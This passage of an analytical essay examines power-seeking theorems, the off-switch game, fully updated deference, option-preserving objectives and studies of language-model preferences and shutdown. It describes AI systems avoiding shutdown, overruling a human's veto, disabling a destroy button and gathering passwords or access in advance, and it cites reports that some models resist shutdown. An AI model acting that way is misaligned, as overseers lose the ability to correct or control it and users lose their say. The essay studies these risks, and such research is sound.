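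This bias can favor acts that risk death. Suppose Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death, and face the same choice again if she survives. Gallow finds that a resolute Sia is more likely to play than to take the safe option, because most of her plans begin with playing, and he extends the result to a sophisticated Sia. He concludes that a bias towards acts that allow more choices later differs from a bias towards acts that guarantee them. A bias towards allowing more choices also doesn't clearly favor removing humans, since other people force decisions on us and a future without them might offer Sia fewer choices.

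The roulette result looks absurd because the model gives a separate random value to being alive after one round, being alive after two rounds, and so on. Someone who cares only about being alive values all of these equally, so each round risks death without offering her anything better.

### Dreamland

Thorstad raises a similar problem for Turner and colleagues' theorems. In an environment much like the hall with three doors, he replaces shutdown with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move between but never leave. Each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a relabeled copy of everything in the other rooms, so the theorems imply that most agents will tend to go there.

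Thorstad thinks that Turner and colleagues must choose between two unwelcome answers. If they accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, we can remove the threat by teaching AI systems about Dreamland. If they reply that a sophisticated agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much alike, they can't infer much from shutdown being a single state, since we could replace it with a thousand similar states without changing what the agent does.

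We can use Kreps's formula to locate the mistake. Suppose Dreamland has ten states and replaces shutdown in the hall, so there are 15 outcomes in all.

| How possible tastes value the ten Dreamland states | Average value of the best one | Share of agents that know their goals and enter |
|---|---|---|
| Independently of one another | 0.91 | 2/3 |
| All the same | 0.50 | 1/6 |

If each possible taste values all ten states equally, nine of them add nothing to a menu that has the tenth, however many tastes the agent might have. Dreamland is then worth exactly as much as shutdown was, and an agent that learns its goal after entering goes to the right room instead. Small differences between the states add little to Dreamland's value. If the ten states share a common value between 0 and 0.9, and each adds its own random amount between 0 and 0.1, the best of them is worth 0.54 on average. Even with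 a million such states, the best would be worth less than 0.55 on average.

The attraction of Dreamland therefore comes from treating its states as unrelated. According to *Generalizing the Power-Seeking Theorems*, earlier versions of the theorems assumed this by making rewards independent and identically distributed across states. The later theorems drop the assumption but count every reassignment of rewards equally, which has a similar effect. Suppose a reward function gives all ten sheep-counting states the same reward. Most reassignments move some of those ten equal rewards to other states, as if valuing two ways of counting sheep equally were no more natural than valuing counting sheep and running a steelworks equally.

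The same problem arises with the rooms. If two of the states in the right room differ only in which corner the agent stands in, they will count as one option under most goals, and the room's advantage shrinks. Sirloin and steak pie likewise count as two options on the menu but as one for the diner. The number of options depends on the possible goals, so counting states can't settle it.

But Thorstad's argument weakens the case for shutdown avoidance less than he suggests. The number of states doesn't matter, but it still matters how many outcomes possible goals value differently. A running system might write more proofs, make more paperclips or reduce disease, and different goals would rank these outcomes differently. A system that is off can do none of these things. So we still have a reason to expect agents with many different goals to avoid shutdown, but it depends on an assumption about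 the goals that doesn't come from the theorems.

### From useful power to pursued power

Thorstad also argues that the case for catastrophe needs many agents to want power so much that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it, and that power's usefulness alone doesn't show that they would. Money would serve many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He makes a similar objection to results about shutdown, which might explain why an AI already trying to disempower us would be hard to stop, but not why it would try.

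His other objection is that even if most reassignments of an agent's values would favor an action, that is little evidence that the agent will take it. For example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If we swapped the two numbers he would rob her, but he couldn't easily have ended up with the swapped values. Adding blackmail and murder to his options greatly increases the number of reassignments that favor a crime, but it doesn't make him any more likely to commit one.

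The objection is strong against an observer who treats all reassignments as equally likely, but weaker if the uncertainty is the agent's own. Thorstad describes the probabilities over reward functions as the agent's credences when he sets out the theorems, although Turner and colleagues meant them as an observer's. An agent has a motive to prepare now for goals it thinks it may turn out to have, but only for those it takes seriously. Someone who can't decide between two humane moral theories may keep money aside for whichever she comes to accept, but she gives no weight to a theory on which robbery is good.

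Tarsney adds that an agent might simply dislike seeking power, in which case no relation of power could predict its choices with certainty. He suspects this wouldn't change the overall tendency as long as we are equally ignorant about whether an agent will dislike seeking power or enjoy it.

### Is power rivalrous?

POWER measures one agent's position and treats everyone else as part of the environment. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they don't yet understand formally when agents that seek POWER will disempower others. One agent's power needn't reduce another's. In Tarsney's example, friends choosing a pizza are so deferential that each could get any topping by asking.

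If someone else is already in the right room and has taken one of its three outcomes, the effect on a newcomer depends on whether agents can share outcomes and how similar their tastes are. If they can share, there is no effect. If they can't, and the other's tastes are unrelated to the newcomer's, the newcomer has two outcomes to choose from instead of three, and its average falls from 3/4 to 2/3. If their tastes are identical, the newcomer has lost its favorite, and its average falls to 1/2. So shared tastes can make a conflict worse when there isn't enough to go round, although they prevented one over the pizza. Other people can also add options. If the person in the room could fetch one outcome from the left room without giving anything up, the newcomer would have four to choose from and an average of 4/5.

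A newcomer that doesn't yet know its goal would give up as much as 1/12 to keep a rival with unrelated tastes from taking an outcome. If the newcomer does know its goal, there is a one-in-three chance that the rival wants its favorite outcome. In that case it would give up 1/4 on average to stop the rival, and otherwise nothing. The overall average is 1/12 either way, but uncertainty gives every newcomer a mild interest in keeping the rival out, while knowing their goals gives a third of newcomers a stronger interest and the rest none. In both cases the conflict arises because the outcomes are scarce.

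### Agents that learn their goals along the way

An agent that doesn't know its goal usually has to act before it finds out. Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), contains a theorem on this case, in which the value of what the agent does beforehand reduces to a trade-off between average reward and POWER. We can derive a simple version from the definition. Suppose the agent learns its reward function when it reaches state s after t steps. Its expected total is then

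the discounted average reward of every state it visits up to and including s + (gᵗ⁺¹/(1 − g)) × POWER(s),

where a state's average reward is the mean of its reward over all the goals the agent thinks possible.

If every state has the same average reward, as it does when rewards are independent and identically distributed, the first part is the same whatever the agent does. An agent that will learn its goal at a fixed time should then go where POWER is highest. This is the closest the AI theorems come to the claim that uncertainty about values produces option-seeking by itself, and it depends on the agent having no idea which states are better.

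Even a little information may change the agent's choice. If it expects each outcome in the left room to be worth 0.1 more than it otherwise would be, the left room is worth 0.77 on average, and the agent chooses it over the extra option on the right. The weight on POWER also depends on when the agent learns its goal. With a discount factor of 0.9, the weight is 8.1 if the agent learns its goal after one step and 1.1 if it learns after 20, so an agent that expects to learn late should care mostly about the reward it gets before then.

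The agent in the hall might do even better by staying there until it knew its goal. It could then go straight to the best of the six outcomes, for an average of 6/7. It would give up as much as 3/28, or about 0.11, to wait, more than it would give up to go right instead of left. The off-switch game is a model in which a human can turn off an AI that is unsure what the human wants. If a person is the agent's only source of information about its goal, as in that game, then staying in the hall also means staying where that person can reach it.

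## What changes when a human makes the later choice?

The agent in the hall had a reason to stay within reach of the person who could tell it its goal. In the off-switch game, that person also makes the final choice. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study a robot that wants a human to get what she wants but doesn't know exactly what that is. It has three possible moves:

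- It can act straight away, bypassing the human. Disabling its off switch is one way to do this.
- It can switch itself off.
- It can propose the action and wait, and the human then either allows it or switches the robot off.

Each move gives the human a menu. The first menu contains only the action, the second only the robot's inactivity, and the third both. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) recounts an example by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who helped invent the game. An AI assistant is considering booking an expensive hotel for a traveler. It estimates that the booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, while not booking is worth 0.

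| What the assistant does | What the traveler can still choose | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Books at once | Hotel | 10 |
| Switches itself off | No hotel | 0 |
| Asks her | Hotel or no hotel | 18 |

If the assistant asks, there is a 60 percent chance that she would like the hotel and accept, in which case it is worth 30 to her on average. Otherwise she declines and gets 0. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18.

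The assistant applies Kreps's formula to the traveler's menu, just as the diner applied it to her own. Because the traveler's satisfaction is the assistant's goal, the arithmetic that led the diner to protect her own options leads the assistant to protect the traveler's. It would give up as much as 8 to keep her able to say no. It doesn't have to learn her exact taste, as long as she knows it when she answers.

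For any proposal, let G be the probability that it is good for her times its average benefit in that case, and let L be the probability that it is bad for her times its average harm in that case. Acting is worth G − L, switching off is worth 0, and asking is worth G. In the hotel example, G is 18 and L is 8. Asking beats the better of the other two moves by the smaller of G and L, which is positive whenever the proposal could be either good or bad for her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this for any beliefs the robot has, provided the human always chooses correctly, and they note that the reasoning matches Good's theorem about free information.

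The result also requires that the traveler's choice depend on what she wants. Suppose there is a one-half chance that lightning will cut the assistant's power before it can book. Waiting through the storm is then worth 5 on average, while booking at once is worth 10. The assistant has a reason to protect itself from lightning, which strikes regardless of what the traveler wants, but this gives it no reason to protect itself from her.

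### When the human makes mistakes

Now suppose the traveler gives the wrong answer with probability p, whatever the hotel is worth to her. Asking is then worth 18(1 − p) − 8p = 18 − 26p. This is less than 10, the value of booking at once, if p is above 8/26, or about 31 percent.

In general, the assistant should stop asking when p is above L/(G + L). In Neth's example the assistant is more confident, with the value equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. G is then 40.5 and L is 0.5, so it should book without asking if the traveler errs more than about 1.2 percent of the time. If the range is 0 to 60, L is 0, so the assistant gains nothing by asking even a perfect chooser, and any chance of a mistake is a reason not to ask. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot certain of the human's preferences will defer only to a perfectly rational human. *The AI off-switch problem as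 a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that a robot facing a human of limited rationality will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

That may be what we want in some cases. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that shouldn't offer an off switch to the unaccompanied toddler it is taking to preschool.

They also consider a human whose mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. In their model, she allows a proposal worth U to her with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/b)), where b measures how erratic she is. If b is 10, she accepts a hotel worth 10 to her 73 percent of the time and one worth 30 about 95 percent of the time. In Russell's example, she would answer wrongly about 14 percent of the time, but asking would still be worth about 16.5 because most of her mistakes would be about hotels that hardly matter to her. If she made mistakes at the same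 rate regardless of the stakes, asking would be worth a little over 14. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops these particular assumptions about beliefs and errors and shows that in every case the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

Designers might try to keep a robot deferential by making it less sure of itself than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated this and found that it gives the robot a stronger incentive to wait. Past a certain point, though, it also makes the robot less useful, because the robot can't tell which actions are worth proposing. Its usefulness drops more when it has more actions to choose from, so it may be hardest to keep a robot deferential in complex work.

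### Listening without obeying

Asking someone's opinion differs from letting her decide. An assistant could hear the traveler's answer and still make the booking itself.

| Chance that her answer is wrong | Book at once | Let her decide | Hear her answer, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 18 | 18 |
| 10% | 10 | 15.4 | 15.4 |
| 40% | 10 | 7.6 | 10 |

The last column is never lower than the other two, since an assistant that has heard her answer can always choose to follow it. So an agent that wants to keep its options open will prefer to hear the answer without being bound by it. At an error rate of 10 percent, the freedom to overrule her is worth nothing because the assistant would follow her answer anyway, but at 40 percent it would book regardless of her answer.

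In Neth's example, an error rate of 2 percent is enough to make letting the traveler decide worth slightly less than 40. Hearing her and then deciding is worth exactly 40, because the assistant books even if she vetoes the booking. This assistant satisfies every assumption of Good's theorem, so hearing from her never lowers its expected utility.

Neth also doubts that every AI agent would choose to learn the answer. Agents that give special weight to bad outcomes, or that use several sets of probabilities, may turn down free information, as the diner did with the chef's coin toss. Good's theorem also assumes that the agent is certain it will revise its beliefs by the rules of probability. Exact revision is computationally intractable in general, and a sophisticated agent would presumably know its updating could go wrong. Neth cites his earlier work showing that it can sometimes be rational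 for such an agent to refuse free information.

Neth agrees that ignoring an answer looks acceptable if the assistant has good reason to distrust it and its initial beliefs are reasonable. But the game was supposed to make robots safe even if designers couldn't specify human values correctly, and specifying the right initial beliefs about those values is presumably just as hard. Suppose the hotel is really worth −30 to the traveler, but the assistant considers any value outside −10 to 90 impossible. She says no, the assistant attributes this to a 2 percent chance of error, and it books the hotel.

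The same reasoning could apply to a plan that would stop climate change but turn the sky permanently orange, an example Neth takes from Russell. Neth argues that even one such failure could be catastrophic, and that we have no good reason to expect failures to be extremely rare. People often misreport what they want, sometimes because they deceive themselves. So an assistant's uncertainty about our preferences can't guarantee that it won't overrule us. This doesn't show that most assistants would, since the margin in favor of asking is large when the range of possible values is wide and the human is fairly reliable.

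### Fully updated deference

A robot may also stop deferring if it finds another way to learn what the human wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in their game the human's use of the switch is the only source of information about the objective. If the robot had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn from those sources, and then decide for itself whether to act.

Suppose the traveler errs 10 percent of the time, so asking her is worth 15.4. The assistant can instead read her old messages and reviews, and expects to misjudge her taste only 2 percent of the time. Deciding for itself is then worth 18 − 26 × 0.02, or about 17.5, so it would give up as much as 2 to take the decision away from her. It would do this while still trying to serve her, because it expects to make fewer mistakes than she would.

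Critics call this the problem of fully updated deference. An AI that has learned all it can about human preferences has no further reason to defer to us, and an AI that foresees this has a reason to avoid being switched off before it finishes learning. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) attributes the argument to MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organization, which made it against the approach of CHAI, Russell's research group at Berkeley. In the post's example, an AI programmed to satisfy human preferences announces that it will fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favorite color. It is unsure only about the color, so people who protested against the paperclips would be telling it something it had already ruled out.

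Designers can't solve this by making the AI believe that human behavior reveals nothing about human preferences. It would then have no reason to defer either, because it would learn nothing from a human's decision to switch it off. An AI that can't tell which of two things people want may also prefer a compromise to letting them choose. If it thought they wanted either paperclips or staples, it could make half paperclips and half staples.

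Defenders of the approach reply that if an AI's initial list of possible human values includes the true ones, and the AI learns correctly, it will be right when it overrules us. On this view, the difficulty is getting the list right, which any AI that learns human values has to do. They add that an AI might remain uncertain for a long time, and its deference would be useful while it did. I. J. Good's theorem gives them some support, since an AI with the right list loses nothing by continuing to listen to us. But one of the main attractions of an off switch is that it should work when the designers have made a mistake. This reply assumes they got the list right, and it doesn't help if they didn't, because an AI that gives no weight to the true values will treat our attempts to correct it as our errors.

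In a different approach, the AI's obedience doesn't depend on what it expects to learn. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) adds a shutdown instruction to each act in the game. It requires that blocking a shutdown always be an inferior move when the human has ordered one, that causing a shutdown always be inferior when she hasn't, and that the robot's preferences about its work be independent of its preferences about shutdown. Non-Archimedean utilities allow one consideration to outrank any amount of another. If obedience outranked hotel quality in this way, no hotel would be good enough to justify disobeying the traveler, however sure the assistant was that she had made a mistake.

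### Penalties for closing off options

Researchers have also tried to design AI objectives that protect options. Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, introduces attainable utility preservation, which gives an agent a task and a set of auxiliary goals. The agent loses reward for any action that changes how well it could achieve the auxiliary goals, compared with doing nothing.

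For example, suppose a factory robot can save 1 unit of time by knocking over some paint. One of its three auxiliary goals is keeping the floor clean, and the spill would reduce what it could achieve on that goal from 10 to 4 without affecting the other two. The average change over the three goals is 2, so if the penalty equals the average change, the robot walks around the paint. The penalty would be the same if its ability to keep the floor clean had risen by 6, so the method discourages it from gaining power as well as from breaking things.

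The auxiliary goals don't have to resemble what the designers want. Turner reports that even randomly generated ones made agents conservative but effective in small grid worlds. The method also worked in larger environments based on Conway's Game of Life, where patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules, and it didn't make agents worse at their tasks. The hope is that an agent that can still pursue random goals can also pursue the right one when its designers work out what it is. The dissertation models this as a game in which the human tells the AI its objective only after the AI has begun to act.

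The penalty measures the agent's own abilities, though, and uses them as a stand-in for ours. This works for the paint, which gets in everyone's way, but not if the robot locks a door and has the only key. The robot can then still do everything it could do before, but the workers can't. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) makes the same general criticism of such measures.

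A future-task penalty similarly reduces the agent's reward for each task that someone might want done later and that the agent's actions have made impossible. But if the penalty counts every lost task, the agent has a reason to interfere with people. If someone eats the last eggs in the fridge, nobody can bake a cake, so the agent might guard the fridge. Designers can avoid this by counting only the tasks that would still have been possible if the agent had done nothing.

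### Measuring the human's options

A designer could measure the person's options directly instead of using the agent's abilities as a stand-in. One measure is empowerment, which Klyubin and colleagues proposed in 2005. It is the capacity of the channel from a person's actions to their outcomes, meaning the most information, in bits, that her choice of action could convey to someone who saw only the outcome. If she can reliably bring about any one of n outcomes, her empowerment is log₂ n. A choice among eight doors gives her 3 bits if each door leads to a different room, and none if they all lead to the same room.

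An AI could increase a person's empowerment without knowing anything about her tastes. But empowerment has the same problem that Pattanaik and Xu found with counting options, because it treats a thousand shades of gray paint as almost 10 bits of freedom. It also doesn't account for whether she could find the shade she wanted.

Heitzig and Potham replace it with a measure of the person's ability to reach goals. A goal is any set of states of the world that she might want. For each goal, the AI uses a model of human behavior to estimate C, the probability that she would reach it, discounted for delay. Her power is

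log₂ of the sum, over all her possible goals, of C raised to the power z,

where z is greater than 1, and they suggest 2. If she can be sure of reaching any one of k goals, this is log₂ k, the same as empowerment. Making z greater than 1 rewards reliability. A person who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit of power. If she can choose only between two coin tosses, each of which decides between a different pair of outcomes, she has a one-half chance of reaching each of four goals. With z equal to 2 the sum is 4 × 1/4 = 1, so she has 0 bits.

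This gives menus an optimal size when an AI decides how many options to offer a person who sometimes picks the wrong one. In the standard model of such errors, she picks the one she wants from k options with probability eᵇ/(eᵇ + k − 1), where b measures how careful she is. Her power is greatest when k is about (eᵇ − 1)/(z − 1), which is about 6 when b and z both equal 2.

| Number of options | Chance that she gets what she wants | Her power in bits |
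|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.63 |
| 6 | 60% | 1.09 |
| 20 | 28% | 0.65 |

Extra options make the person more likely to pick the wrong one, so Kreps's monotonicity fails here even though she feels no temptation or regret. An AI that maximized her empowerment would still offer her as many options as it could.

Heitzig and Potham also use the same objective to derive when an AI asks a person to confirm an order. Suppose she gives or confirms the wrong order one time in ten, each step of delay reduces the value of reaching her goal by 1 percent, and a failed confirmation sends her back to the start. Her discounted chance of getting what she wants is 0.89 if the AI obeys at once and 0.96 if it asks her to confirm once. A second confirmation would lower the figure slightly, so the AI asks only once.

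The paper's result about off switches is less reassuring. In a model with a pause button and a destroy button, the AI usually leaves the pause button working but disables the destroy button, because its help makes the person more powerful and destroying it would end that help permanently. It may also disable the pause button if it expects her to press either button too often or if she depends heavily on its help. An AI that protects her options in general may thus take away her option to destroy it, which is the one we most want her to keep. The paper suggests adjustments, such as making the AI assume that it might start to act randomly or against people's power, so that it would make people less dependent on it. These are predictions from small theoretical models, and the paper calls for independent attempts to break the approach.

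*Constructive Alignment* proposes that an AI trying to satisfy a person should be constrained to preserve her options when her preferences are uncertain. The paper adds that counting the external outcomes she could reach isn't enough, because the AI also influences her beliefs and tastes. A film service might keep its whole catalog available while its recommendations train her to want only one kind of film. The paper gives formulas for its four other constraints but states this one only in words, so it is unclear how an AI should weigh her present wishes against her future options.

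### An assistant that gathers access in advance

Suppose the traveler will ask for one of ten equally likely services next month, and each is worth 1 to her if the assistant can provide it. The assistant can provide four of them with its present access, and could provide nine if it also had her bank password and passport details. The extra access is worth 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 to her, calculated as in the diner example. An assistant that doesn't know what she will want therefore has a reason to collect passwords and money now.

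The off-switch game does not prevent this if the assistant assumes that a longer menu is never worse for her. That same assumption gives the assistant a reason to want options for her. It could propose collecting a password before doing so, but it would already be sure that she benefits from the password. L is then 0, so asking her gains nothing, and if she might refuse by mistake, asking is worse than taking the password.

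The assistant has left out the chance that the access will do harm, because it might misunderstand her or a thief might take control of it. If this happens with probability f and does 10 units of harm, the access is worth 0.5(1 − f) − 10f, which is positive only when f is below about 4.8 percent. An assistant that puts f at 1 percent expects her to gain 0.4. If she puts it at 10 percent, she expects to lose 0.55. Being unsure about her tastes doesn't raise the assistant's estimate of f, so it may be very unsure what she wants and still take the password.

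She can get most of the benefit in safer ways. If she can share a password in a minute when the need arises, the assistant gains nothing by holding it a month early. Money takes longer to accumulate, but it could go into an account that only she controls, so she would have the same menu without relying on the assistant to hand the money over. The difficult cases are options that the assistant has to acquire early and that only it can use. Heitzig and Potham give the example of an AI that does research to help people and tells them everything it finds. If only the AI can understand some of the findings, it may gain more power than the people it is helping.

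Other people may also lose options. If the assistant reserves rooms in five cities in case she wants to visit one of them, other travelers can't book those rooms. The game includes only her gains and losses, so an assistant that defers to her perfectly may still take options from everyone else. Heitzig and Potham's objective adds up power across the whole population in a way that favors those who have least. Suppose four people have 1 bit of power each. With one setting of the objective's inequality parameter, no increase for three of them can make up for reducing the fourth to 0.

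### Does keeping one's own options open protect other people's?

The traveler could keep her veto because the assistant's goal was to satisfy her. If the assistant were just as unsure of its own tastes and didn't care about hers, her answer wouldn't help it choose. It might still keep the hotel room free so that it could make the later choice itself.

Some writers hope that an AI of this second kind would be safe anyway. They propose basing alignment, the task of making AI act as we would want, on what an uncertain agent wants for itself. Such an agent can't foresee which resources, discoveries or goals will matter to it later, so it should avoid irreversible acts and keep many futures open. Humans produce ideas and ways of life that it couldn't produce alone, so it should leave us free to keep producing them. Nobody would have to write down human values or settle whose values should count.

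The proposal is partly sound. An AI that expects to learn more about its goals has the same reason for restraint as the planner with the forest, and causing human extinction is about as irreversible as an act can be. The proposal is also clear about its limits. It protects people only as long as they keep producing something new, and it provides no way to measure how many possible futures an act rules out.

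But an AI can keep its own options open by closing other people's. The planner who leaves the forest standing may fence everyone else out of it, and where one party's power comes at another's expense, free people may threaten the AI's options as well as add to them. Variety also has diminishing returns for the AI, as extra options did for the agent collecting them. Suppose it needs one good idea, and the best idea from each community is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1. The expected value of the best idea is then 0.99 with 100 communities and 0.91 with 10. If the AI could use the land and energy of the other 90 for anything worth more than 0.08 to it, uncertainty about its own future needs would not give it enough reason to spare them. An AI that thought a rare idea might be worth far more than the rest would keep more communities, but it would choose how many for its own purposes,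 without giving them a say.

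## Do today's AI systems keep options open because their goals are uncertain?

An AI system might collect options because it has a fixed goal, because of a habit from training, or because its designers told it to. We could put the behavior down to uncertain goals only under four conditions:

1. The system doesn't yet know its objective.
2. It will learn the objective while it can still use the options.
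3. It endorses the objective, meaning that it already counts achieving it as good.
4. It bears the cost of keeping the options. Otherwise its keeping them doesn't tell us much.

Three kinds of system look like candidates, but none clearly meets all four conditions.

| Condition | Agent pretrained without a reward | Assistant awaiting an instruction | Model that developers may retrain |
|---|---|---|---|
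| Doesn't know its objective | Yes | Yes | In part |
| Will learn it in time | Yes | Yes | Only its successor will |
| Endorses it | No | Perhaps | Probably not |
| Bears the cost | No | Rarely | Rarely |

### Pretraining without a reward

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent has a reward function from the start, but in reward-free exploration it explores first and receives one later. Theorists mostly want the agent to gather enough varied data to work out a good policy for whatever reward it gets. In a related method, unsupervised skill learning, the agent learns a set of policies, called skills, that may be useful.

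*The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) analyzes methods that train an agent to have distinguishable skills. The agent picks a skill at random, carries it out, and scores well if an observer could identify the skill from the states the agent visits. Formally, training maximizes the mutual information between skills and states. Empowerment measures the mutual information between a person's actions and their outcomes.

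Each policy produces a lottery over states, as in the power-seeking theorems. The achievable lotteries form a solid with flat faces and corners. Every reward function has a best policy at some corner, and every corner is best for some reward function. An agent prepared for every reward function would have a skill for each corner, just as the diner's complete menu would have every dish that ranks first in some mood. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that the learned skills lie at corners, but that they generally miss some corners, however many skills the agent learns. Past a certain number, new skills only duplicate old ones.

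Their main theorem is more favorable. Suppose the agent starts from some average pattern of behavior, an adversary picks the reward function, and the agent then adapts. The agent's loss is its shortfall in reward plus a penalty that grows as its behavior moves away from the starting pattern. Starting from the average behavior of the learned skills gives the smallest worst-case loss.

For example, an agent might be able to settle in any of three rooms. If it starts by dividing its time equally among them, its worst-case loss is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.10. If it starts by spending 80 percent of its time in one room and 10 percent in each of the others, the adversary can put a large reward in a neglected room, and the loss is the logarithm of 10, or about 2.30. But if the designers expect a large reward to be in the first room with probability 0.8 and in each of the others with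 probability 0.1, the uneven start has an expected loss of about 0.64, compared with 1.10 for the equal start. So the theorem describes how to prepare for the worst case, whereas Kreps's diner weighs each taste by its probability.

This agent prepares for an unknown objective but fails the third condition, because it maximizes mutual information without considering the later reward. The designers, not the agent, are uncertain about the objective, and they respond by paying to train an agent whose goal is variety.

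The same is true of a series of experiments with POWER, Turner and colleagues' measure of the average best return available from a state. Researchers calculated it for agents on small grids. On a three-by-three grid, an agent that can move one cell or stay, and looks only one step ahead, has a POWER of 3/4 in a corner and 5/6 in the center. In mazes, short-sighted agents had the most POWER at any junction, while far-sighted agents' POWER was concentrated in a few central cells. The researchers then put a human and a dominant AI on the same grid. The two tended to compete over useful positions even when their final goals didn't conflict.

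However, each simulated agent knew its own reward function, as in Turner and colleagues' theorems, and only the observer was uncertain about it. The rewards were also independent from cell to cell, the same assumption that made Thorstad's Dreamland look attractive.

Developers of the most widely used systems have since kept the order of training but changed its first stage. They train a language model to predict text, then train it further to act as an assistant. The model learns its specific task only when a user types a request.

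### Assistants awaiting an instruction

An assistant is more like the diner. It doesn't know what the next user will want, it will find out before it has to answer, and its training has pushed it to treat the request as its goal. But a chatbot does nothing between messages, so it has no opportunity to keep or gain options, unlike an agent that works for hours with tools and accounts, such as the travel assistant that could collect passwords in advance.

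Whether such an agent would give something up for options also depends on whether its preferences have the right structure. Kreps's theorem assumes a single complete and transitive ranking, and the option-value formula requires stable rates of exchange as well.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether 23 language models rank outcomes consistently. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as the model receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked each model which of two it would prefer. They repeated each question with the two outcomes in the opposite order, then fitted a utility to each outcome. Preferences form a cycle if a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. A model that answered at random would have cycles in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models had them in less than 1 percent. The utility of a lottery was closer to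 the average utility of its prizes in larger models. When the largest models answered open questions in their own words, they gave the answer with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time.

This is good evidence for a single ranking, but the models faced no consequences. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026), 20 models chose between two tasks and then started on the one they chose. When the tasks were Quora questions, more capable models had fewer cycles in their preferences (correlation −0.67). For longer professional tasks, the correlation was weak (−0.25) and could have been due to chance once models that strongly favored options in a particular position were excluded.

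Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues argue in *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) that a model's ranking of outcomes depends on what it is doing. They had five models choose among 50 outcomes while writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video script, and with no writing task. The rankings in different contexts had an average correlation of 0.96, so the broad order held. But 60.8 percent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts. For the median pair of outcomes, the rate at which a model would trade one for the other was 2.47 times as high in one context as in another. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death in a given world region for six of seven regions when writing a school essay, but for none when writing a news article.

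A shift of that size matters little for which outcome ranks first but a lot for option value. An agent that would give up 10 minutes of computing time for an option in one context might give up 25 in another. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether a model's preferences changed or only its guess about what the user wanted. If only the guess changed, the models may have aimed to suit the user throughout and treated the context as information about how to do so. Other influences are harder to explain that way, such as the order of the options and the method of asking, which *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) lists among the things that change models' choices.

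Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, had four models read medical cases and either diagnose a disease, rule it out or defer the decision. They separately asked the models how likely the disease was, then worked out how much weight each model's decisions seemed to give to avoiding a false alarm, a missed disease and a deferral. These fitted weights accounted for 61 to 82 percent of each model's decisions, while the models' self-reported weights accounted for 24 to 60 percent.

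The models' readiness to defer depended partly on the wording of the prompt. In some settings they deferred almost every time, which looks like a strong preference for keeping options open, but they became much more decisive when the prompt included a probability, even one the same model had already given. Their uncertainty was also about the patient, not their own goals.

Finally, a model may rank outcomes consistently without making any effort to get the ones it prefers. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities for seven models, which correctly predicted 94.4 percent of held-out choices. They then told each model that if its essay, translation or other writing won a competition, a sponsor would fund an outcome from near the top or near the bottom of its ranking. Judges who didn't know which outcome each piece was for preferred the work done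 for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2 percent of the time, which is no better than chance.

Urging the models to try hard improved their work in 25 of 28 combinations of model and task, so they could have done better. They may not have believed in the sponsor, but their work did get worse when the outcome it would fund was harmful. If a model won't work harder for an outcome it ranks highly, we shouldn't assume it would give something up just to keep that outcome available.

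### Shutdown and other fixed-goal tests

Researchers have also looked for instrumental behavior directly, usually by giving a model a task and checking whether it tries to copy itself, gather resources or avoid oversight. In shutdown studies, they tell the model that it will be turned off before it finishes and watch for interference. Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, cite evidence from this work that some advanced models resist shutdown.

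Their own experiment was a game in which the model picks 1, 2 or 3 and earns that many points. Picking 3 also brought a bad consequence, such as shutdown, deletion or closer oversight, with a severity from 0 to 10. In another version, picking 2 earned the model free time. Of 48 combinations of model and consequence, they found a coherent trade-off in only 5 and no detectable trade-off in 26. (The paper's introduction gives a slightly lower share of coherent cases, 8.3 percent.)

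They also varied whether more rounds would follow. If picking 3 meant certain shutdown, a player who wanted only points should pick 3 in the last round. With two rounds left, the player should pick 2 and then 3, for a total of 5 points instead of 3. Avoiding shutdown would then be a way to get more points. The models' choices didn't fit this kind of planning.

Mazeika and colleagues found more sign of means-end reasoning. They wrote 20 scenarios in which two starting situations led to a good or a bad ending with different probabilities. Larger models' utilities for the starting situations came closer to what the endings and their probabilities would justify, but this pattern disappeared when the probabilities were unrealistic. The models' utilities also correlated moderately and positively with how much non-coercive power an outcome would give an AI, regardless of model size. Larger models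 were more opposed to coercive power, though some capable ones were exceptions.

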